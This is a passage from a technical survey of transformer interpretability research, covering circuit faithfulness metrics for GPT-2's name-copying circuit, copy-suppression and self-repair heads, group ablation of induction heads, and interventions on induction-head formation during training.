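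This is a lenient test, because the experimenter may choose whichever $K$ makes a head look important, and a change in either direction counts. Name mover 9.6 passed because removing it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. (The same set of results gives the complete circuit a logit difference of 2.62, although the faithfulness score implies 3.10. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.)

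### How the faithfulness score depends on the ablation

The 87 percent comes from one particular way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the method. They list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units, such as heads or individual neurons;
- whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along certain connections;
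- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether to remove the original signal or restore it in a corrupted run;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but measured its faithfulness by replacing whole outputs. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, at the specified positions, the median score rose to well over 100 percent. A score above 100 percent means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does. This test matches the original hypothesis most closely, so its result counts against the claim that the circuit reproduces the model.

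Using values from individual three-name prompts instead of averages lowered the score, though the difference was statistically significant only when whole outputs were replaced. Ablating the components outside the circuit at every position, and the circuit's heads at none, also lowered the score compared with distinguishing between positions. Some combinations of choices produced scores below zero, which means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

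The score also depended on details that a paper might not report. It rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to compute the averages, and the original study had used only about seven per template. It was also higher when the repeated name came first in the prompt than when it came second.

The circuit's score even depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, which gave much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the first method gives 100 percent. The second method averages 75 percent and 200 percent, which gives 137.5 percent.

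On some prompts the score reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. These outliers make the average of the percentages unreliable, but scores also varied widely within the middle half of the prompts. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others, and these errors cancel, as they can in causal scrubbing.

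Miller and colleagues think the ablation helps define the task, and they do not conclude that one method is right. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to supply that information to do well. Mean ablation over three-name prompts keeps that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and resampling leaves it intact, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier study had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits against the circuit defined by zero ablation, and none fully recovered it, but the methods themselves used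 or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit defined by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly, after being adapted where necessary to work on connections.

### Testing the circuit against chance

A score of 87 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would achieve. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits, including this one. For the name task, they replaced missing connections with values from a sentence with different names. Their three strictest tests describe an ideal circuit:

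- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to have the higher logit difference. The test allows the circuit's share to differ from one half by 0.1. The name circuit did better than the model on only 24 percent of prompts, so it failed.
- **Independence.** If the circuit does all the work, the performance of what remains after its removal should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model. The test found a relationship ($p = 0.01$), which suggests that components outside the circuit still carry information relevant to the task.
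- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing useful. Some connections failed, and the researchers could remove about 20 percent of them with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail it completely, although the two would be almost indistinguishable in practice. Failing the minimality test is also a mild criticism, since a circuit with some unnecessary connections may still describe the mechanism correctly. The independence result is more serious because it agrees with the earlier failure on completeness. An induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model passed both the independence and minimality tests.

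Shi and colleagues also found that the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. This rules out the possibility that almost any large part of the model would suffice, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size can still lack a connection that the task requires. Removing the name circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size, whether drawn from the whole model or only from the part outside the name circuit.

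Knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when the replacement values came from sentences with other names, but not when they were zero. This seems paradoxical, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with three-name prompts in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than replacing those of the circuit's 26 heads.

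A likely reason is that when every head processes the same three-name prompt, the model has no information favoring either of the original names, so the logit difference should be near zero. When only the circuit's heads process that prompt, the other heads still respond to the original sentence and can push the difference below zero. A larger fall in performance therefore doesn't always mean that the removed components contributed more.

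Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute such results to interactions, in which the effect of one head depends on the other heads. For a single head, the interaction is the difference between the effect of noising it and the effect of denoising it. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two methods' rankings of heads was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 with three-name prompts. Denoising gave duplicate-token and previous-token heads almost no importance, because restoring one of them has little effect while the heads that use its output are still corrupted. The importance assigned to a head in this circuit depends on the direction of patching and the choice of corrupted prompt, even when the head's function is well understood.

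### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in fewer than 1 percent of prompts, so these cases have little effect on an average logit difference. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the circuit chooses the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

They also calculated faithfulness on a scale where the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. Under mean ablation, the original 26 heads scored 0.956. The circuit reproduced 99.5 percent of the model's correct answers but only 15.2 percent of its errors. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer in the other 84.8 percent of the cases the model got wrong.

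The replacement value again made a large difference:

| Replacement | Faithfulness | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled from three-name prompts | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal constant | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

Resampling gives the lowest faithfulness but reproduces the most of the model's errors. This does not necessarily make it a better test of the mechanism, because a circuit that performs worse chooses the wrong name more often and will sometimes do so on the same prompts as the model. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to improve agreement by changing the replacement values. Simply shifting the logits towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors.

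Circuits found by automatic methods share this weakness with those assembled by hand. Three automatic methods produced circuits for the same task that reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 percent of the model's errors under mean ablation, although all three were designed to match the model's full output, not just the right answers.

To find what the original circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore at particular positions. They selected 63 additions and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. With the additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of these errors, up from 14.2 percent, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind did worse, as did a simple shift of the logits. In one case, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers,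 and the circuit, like the model, chose "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

The omitted heads therefore help explain particular mistakes, partly by changing how heads already in the circuit behave. The overall improvement is much smaller than the rise to 75.1 percent, because the model gives far more correct answers than wrong ones. On these figures, the larger circuit reproduces about 137 more of the model's errors but disagrees with about 106 more of its correct answers.

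## Heads that suppress copying and heads that compensate after ablation

In GPT-2 small's name circuit, three name movers write the answer, but removing all three barely lowers the logit difference because backup heads take over. From ablation alone, the name movers would have seemed hardly to matter. The same problem can arise with only two heads. Suppose heads A and B each copy the right name, and a later component adds 3 to the logit difference whether it receives one copy or two. The rest of the model subtracts 1.

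| Head A | Head B | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 2 | Right |
| Ablated | Intact | 2 | Right |
| Intact | Ablated | 2 | Right |
| Ablated | Ablated | −1 | Wrong |

The model needs at least one of the two heads to produce the answer, but ablating them one at a time doesn't reveal this, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

The table would look the same if B copied the name only when A did not. Head A would do all the copying in the intact model and B would do none, yet each head would score zero when ablated alone. A head unrelated to names would also score zero. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure what a head contributes in the intact model and how the other components change when it is ablated.

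### Direct and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate two effects of an ablation. The total effect is the change in the output when every later component recomputes from its altered input, as in an ordinary ablation. The direct effect is the change when everything else keeps its value from the intact run, so that only the head's own contribution to the final residual stream differs. For the logit of a chosen token,

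$$\text{total} = \text{logit}' - \text{logit}, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{w \cdot (h' - h)}{S}.$$

Here $h$ is what the head normally writes at the last position, $h'$ is the replacement, $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's logit, and $\text{logit}'$ is the logit after the ablation. $S$ is the factor the final normalisation divides the stream by in the intact run.

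Ablating a previous-token head can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, because the head works through the keys of later heads. More surprisingly, ablating a head can also have a large direct effect and a small total effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

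McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two ways that ablating a component can have a total effect of zero. In both versions, an early component writes a value $u$. In the first, a later component writes nothing while the early one is intact and writes $u$ when it is ablated, so the output is always $u$. In the second, which they call erasure, the later component always writes the negative of whatever the early one wrote, so the output is always zero. The early component's contribution reaches the output only in the first version.

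### How head 10.7 suppresses copying

Two heads in the name circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the right name and lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that this apparently harmful behaviour helps GPT-2 small on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. The mechanism has three steps:

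1. Earlier components predict a token that is already in the text. In doing so, they write that token's output direction into the residual stream at the current position.
2. The query of head 10.7 reads this direction and matches the key at the token's earlier position, so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

An induction head finds its target by matching the token before it. Head 10.7 instead attends to previous occurrences of the token that the model is about to predict, so its attention depends on what the earlier copying heads have written.

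McDougall and colleagues tested steps 2 and 3 on the weights. They represented each attended token by the output of the first MLP, which they treat as its effective embedding. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token made its logit one of the ten that fell most. To test the matching, they used a token's output direction as the query, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and outputs, so the head might have been matching similar vectors. To check this, they used effective embeddings as queries too, and the match was much weaker.

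They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this account covers. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowered the token's own logit. They replaced everything else with averages. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the intact predictions and those of this restricted version, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when they mean-ablated the head's direct contribution, the share explained is

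$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%.$$

Most of the shortfall comes from restricting what the head writes. That restriction alone scored 81.1 percent, while restricting only where the head attends scored 95.2 percent. The account did best in the 1 percent of cases where the head mattered most, explaining 88.1 percent. This is unusually good coverage for one head across general web text. However, the account covers only the head's direct effect, which carries most of its influence on the loss, and it does not predict how strongly the head will suppress a given token.

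Head 10.7 also suppresses tokens other than names. On repeated random tokens, induction heads raise the logit of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, while head 10.7 lowers that logit more than any other head in the model. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and a weaker form in the Pythia models.

Why models develop such heads is less clear. Head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it, so it may exist to restrain confident predictions. It may instead correct crude copying by earlier heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) offers some support for this second idea. In a 160-million-parameter model, a group of copying heads was already worsening predictions on the paper's task at training step 1,800, and a group of suppressing heads first reliably helped at step 6,000. But *Structure Development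 in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and cannot receive its output, so it can hardly be responding to an error the copying head has just made.

### Why removing a copying head silences the suppressor

When researchers ablate the name movers, the residual stream at the final "to" no longer contains a strong prediction of "Mary". Head 10.7's query then matches "Mary" less well, so the head attends to the name less and suppresses it less. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and the suppression heads subtract 1. If ablating the name movers also stops the suppression, the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. The lost suppression offsets a third of the drop, although no other head has started to copy.

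To see how much of the self-repair on the name task works this way, McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and recorded how each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. Suppression heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied 39 percent of the total compensation, and much of the rest came from backup heads. When the name movers predict a name, the suppression heads attend to it more and lower its logit. The backup heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, but they attend to it less when the name movers predict it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the suppression heads lower the logit less and the backup heads raise it more.

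The signal that controls the backup heads is still unknown. When the researchers removed the correct name's output direction from the change that reached these heads' queries, most of the heads behaved much as before. The output direction doesn't fully explain the suppression heads' behavior either.

Suppression heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 fails to suppress a token, the residual stream still strongly predicts that token when it reaches head 11.10, so 11.10 suppresses it more. Ablating 10.7 alone therefore also understates its importance.

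### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

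In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", removing an attention layer caused one later attention layer to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is the Hydra effect. Late MLPs also compensated, because they lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model and lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that token was removed. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92 percent of the variance in compensation.

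This model was trained without dropout, the suspected cause of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout could still contribute in models that use it.

Rushing and Nanda extended the test from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They resample-ablated heads in models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. For each head, they focused on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. For head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect did not clearly predict how far the logit would fall.

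Some of this repair needs no other head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size. A head that strongly promotes the right token usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing it shrinks the stream. The factor falls from $S$ to $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If no later component changes its output, the logit changes by

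$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{direct effect}).$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, ablating the head has a direct effect of −0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so rescaling from normalisation alone offsets nearly two-fifths of the direct loss.

How often the normalisation factor falls after ablation depends on the replacement value. For head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, it fell on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resampling, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been promoting the token. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

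They estimate that normalisation restores about 30 percent of an ablated head's direct effect on average, but regard this as a rough indication. The estimate uses only the tokens where each head matters most, and it clips values to between 0 and 100 percent. The paper also describes the 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Erasure accounts for another part of the compensation. If an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for ablating head 30.8 restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons responsible differed between prompts, so researchers cannot simply disable a fixed list of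 them.

### Does a backup switch on, or was it already responding?

Rushing and Nanda thought the term "backup" misleading even for the name circuit, because the backup heads also move names in ordinary text when no other head has been ablated. These heads began to copy names in the original task too when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that successive layers refine a running guess, so a later head does a job if the stream indicates that the job is still needed.

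Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that compensation comes from a response that is always present. They studied four instruction-tuned models judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to intermediate values instead of only removing their signal. Let $\lambda$ be 1 at a neuron's normal value, −1 at its value for the opposite statement and 0 halfway between. A backup that waits for failure should stay flat until $\lambda$ falls past some threshold. Instead, the contribution $E$ of a later component approximately followed a straight line:

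$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 later components they tested, and negative for 52 of them. A negative slope means the component contributes more to the right verdict as the original signal weakens. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test with the method followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation in the cases they checked. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 30 percent because it measures changes in particular components' contributions.

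This account fits head 10.7 well, because the head already responds to the strength of a prediction in the intact model. It is less convincing as an explanation of all self-repair. Tests on intermediate values show the response is smooth, but a gentle curve might fit as well as a line. Three of the ten heads in the name circuit did not fit, and most of the evidence comes from one task that does not involve copying.

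### Ablating a whole group of heads

If other heads can compensate for a missing one, researchers can remove the possible substitutes at the same time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Richard Zhe Wang, 2026) did this for induction. Wang used the weights to calculate a composition score for every pair of heads, linked the pairs with exceptionally high scores, and grouped the linked heads with a standard clustering algorithm. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained all five heads he had identified as induction heads from their attention on repeated random tokens.

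Wang then froze the group by replacing each head's attention-weighted average of value vectors with its mean over all positions and prompts in a reference corpus. This form of mean ablation makes each head write the same vector at every position, whatever the text.

His measure, the induction gain, is the loss on 128 random tokens minus the loss when the same tokens appear again. In the intact model the loss fell from 12.61 to 0.21 nats, a gain of 12.40. With the group frozen, it fell only from 12.41 to 11.76. Wang compared each frozen set with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

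| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number | Induction gain destroyed | Median of random sets | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Group without the five induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

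Head 4.11 has the strongest K-composition with each of the five induction heads, yet freezing it removed only 1.9 percent of the gain. Freezing the other 24 heads removed 13.5 percent, which is not clearly more than chance, since freezing one of the random sets removed 36.1 percent. Freezing 4.11 and the 24 together removed 72.9 percent. As in the two-head example, either part can produce most of the gain without the other.

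Wang concludes that the group contains redundant mechanisms for induction. Redundancy explains the interaction between 4.11 and the 24 heads, but it may not explain all of the 72.9 percent. Some of those heads may supply information that the induction heads use, so freezing them would disrupt induction at an earlier step. The figures for the induction heads and the rest of the group add up to 133.7 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for the whole group, which would be expected if the two parts partly depend on each other.

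Wang repeated the experiment in six models, including GPT-2 small. The figure for random sets in the first row is slightly different because he drew new sets.

| Model | Heads in the group | Five induction heads | Whole group | Random, matched by layer | Random, from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
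| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Values above 100 percent mean that the model predicted the repeated tokens worse than it had the first time. The effect appears in every model, but the evidence that it is specific to the group varies and is strong in the two smaller GPT-2 models. GPT-Neo loses most of its copying even when Wang freezes random heads, so its result is weak evidence about the group, which he treats as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the group is so large that half of each layer-matched random set had to come from the group itself. Freezing random sets from outside the group did little damage, but those sets could not match the group's distribution across layers.

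Ablating the five induction heads in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large may have little effect because other induction heads keep working as before, rather than because of extreme self-repair. Wang chose the five highest-scoring heads in every model, whatever its size, and larger models probably have more induction heads. These results do not contradict Rushing and Nanda's remark that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, because redundancy among active heads requires no change in any later component.

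Group ablation is therefore better than single ablation at showing that a set of heads matters collectively, because it removes many of the substitutes, but it is worse at locating the mechanism. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which hardly narrows the search. Even in GPT-2 small, ablating the group raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 40 percent. The loss of useful copying may explain some of that drop, but the heads probably have other functions too.

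Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, offer a more precise way to find substitutes. They first choose a primary set of heads, $P$, and then compare the effect of ablating another head $u$ with the set removed and with it present:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

Here $z_M$ is the model's logits with the heads in $M$ ablated, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much a change in logits alters the output probabilities. In the two-head example, ablating B has no effect while A is intact but a large effect once A is ablated, so B has positive growth, whereas an irrelevant head has zero growth. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant head using only each head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect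 in the intact model.

On the name task, the researchers used the three name movers as the primary set. Removing these heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28 out of 2.57, but also removing the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations. Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to 40 percent, so damage alone does not explain the ranking.

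Some of this agreement is expected, because the original study also identified the backup heads by removing the name movers and looking for changes. Gong and colleagues avoided this circularity in a further test. They removed the name movers but held the backup heads they had found at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not compensate, and the logit difference fell sharply. The method still requires someone to choose the primary heads, so it cannot reveal the backups of a head that nobody suspects is important.

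## Intervening on copying circuits during training

Almost every experiment so far altered a finished model or a saved snapshot of one. Ablating a head in such a model shows how much the model relies on it, but the other components learned their weights while the head was there. Later layers may depend on its output only because it was available. Without it, they might have learned to use another source, and the model might have gained the same ability. To find out whether an ability needs a head at all, researchers have to prevent the head from forming and see what the model learns. Ablation after training can also miss a head's importance, since a head that seems useless in the finished model may have helped it learn.

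### Removing heads and training without them

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on a model that takes about seven minutes to train on a laptop. Each training sequence has the form "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for labels. The model has to give the label that followed the repeated image, in this case 0. The labels are assigned at random in every sequence, so the model cannot memorise the pairings.

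The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. It first learned only that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50 percent accuracy and a loss of ln 2. After a long plateau, the loss fell suddenly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent. Induction heads formed in the second layer during this drop. All eight heads in that layer attended more to the correct label than to the incorrect one, head 1.3 most strongly.

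The researchers first ablated one second-layer head at a time in the finished model. Only ablating head 1.3 changed accuracy noticeably, and accuracy still stayed at about 98 percent. They then kept one head and ablated the other seven. Head 1.3 alone also reached about 98 percent, and head 1.2 alone reached 75 percent. The seven weaker heads together can therefore match head 1.3, although ablating them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

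Next, they trained new networks from the same random starting weights, with only one second-layer head active from the beginning. All eight learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat later than the full network. Head 1.2 can therefore learn the whole task when it is the only second-layer head in training, even though it gets a quarter of the answers wrong when it is the only one left in the finished model.

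Several induction heads seem to form because they speed up learning. With only head 1.3 and any one other head active, the loss fell almost as early as with all eight. Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence that later heads form to correct the errors of earlier ones. Head 1.3 alone fails on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, and the other heads also seem to do worse on those sequences than on average. But when the researchers gave each head a perfect attention pattern, head 1.3 made its remaining mistakes mostly on two of the five labels, which heads 1.1 and 1.5 copied almost without error.

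The first layer's three previous-token heads again appeared useless under pattern-preserving ablation, as removing them all left accuracy at 99.85 percent. When the researchers instead held the second layer's values fixed and let its patterns change, removing these heads lowered accuracy to 69.87 percent. Removing the other five first-layer heads gave an accuracy of 34.27 percent with patterns fixed and 99.32 percent with values fixed. These five heads mainly affect what the induction heads copy, a role that the textbook circuit leaves out.

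### Clamping parts of the circuit

To clamp a component is to hold its activations at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. Singh and colleagues used clamping to find out which parts of the induction circuit delay the others. They divided the circuit into three parts, and held each one at its ideal behaviour in a different way:

- The **previous-token part** attends one position back and copies what it finds forward. For "A 0 B 1 A", the researchers gave the second layer the shifted sequence "A A 0 B A" and recorded its attention patterns. They then used those patterns with values from the original sequence.
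- The **matching part** compares the current image with the earlier ones. To clamp it and the previous-token part together, the researchers set the induction head's attention to 1 on the right label and 0 elsewhere.
- The **copying part** turns the attended label into a prediction. The researchers replaced it by using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the labels' logits.

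The researchers clamped activations because fixing weights gave misleading results. In one trial, they took the first layer from a finished network and trained only the second. Learning was much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization. The first layer was fully trained in every case, but the second had to learn which directions of the residual stream to read, and some initial weights suited the trained first layer better than others.

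For the main experiments, they used a network with 1.3 as the only active head in the second layer.

| Parts clamped | Parts left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token and matching | Small plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
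| Previous-token and copying | Matching | Nearly a smooth exponential curve |
| Previous-token and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential curve |

Clamping only the attention pattern of one previous-token head changed little, so learning where to attend in the first layer was not the main obstacle. Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop comes from the interaction of the three parts. No run left only the previous-token part to be learned, so the evidence that it would also learn smoothly is indirect.

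The division into parts also explains why some datasets delay induction heads. Adding more kinds of image slowed the learning of only the matching part, while adding more labels slowed only the copying part. Either change delays the whole circuit. The main results held across five sets of random starting weights, but they concern one small task in which copying is the only way to succeed.

### Why the loss falls suddenly

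Singh and colleagues explain the drop with a toy model that learns three vectors whose product has to match a target. The same behaviour appears with three single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2 .$$

Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $bc\,(1-abc)$. If all three numbers start near zero, $bc$ is tiny, so $a$ hardly moves, and the same is true of $b$ and $c$. Improving one of them barely helps until the others have grown.

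Suppose each number starts at 0.01. When all three are learning, they take about 98 units of time to reach 0.5. If $c$ is clamped at 1, the other two take only about 4 units. If $b$ and $c$ are both clamped at 1, $a$ takes about 0.7, and the loss falls exponentially with no plateau. Similarly, copying labels accurately does little to help an induction head that still attends to the wrong ones.

Clamping can reveal this, whereas intervening on a saved snapshot shows only what the model can do at that point, not what slowed its learning. If $b$ and $c$ are set to 1 in snapshots from the toy model's ordinary training, the loss depends only on $a$. It still appears to fall suddenly, because $b$ and $c$ held $a$ back for most of training. The researchers found the same with the real network. When they corrected the induction head's attention in each snapshot, copying seemed to emerge abruptly,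 although it improves smoothly when the attention is right throughout training.

### Training that does not reward copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened on the training of much larger models. They changed which tokens count towards the loss and left the architecture and the text alone. A token does not count if the pair it forms with the token before it has already occurred in the same context. The excluded positions are

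$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

In "D urs ley ... D urs ley", the second "urs" and "ley" are in $\mathcal{M}$. The model still receives them as input, but the training loss excludes its predictions of them. The method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

HAPAX removes the reward for induction and also teaches the model to avoid literal copying. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the correct token has never followed the current token in that context, so a model that predicted by literal induction would always be wrong there. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

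The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX excluded 31.7 percent. At the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 percent lower in the HAPAX model. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and there was no sudden change. Training on fewer tokens does not explain the difference. After 5,000 steps, a control model that excluded the same number of positions at random copied with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the HAPAX model.

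The HAPAX model also did badly on few-shot tasks whose answer must be picked from the prompt, such as choosing the first of three words, where its accuracy was 19.1 percent instead of 94.9 percent. But the researchers were mainly interested in 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital, whose answers do not appear in the question. They gave five examples in each prompt, then repeated the test with prompts in which no example had the same answer as the question.

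| Abstractive tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages and answering questions (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
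| **All 34** | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

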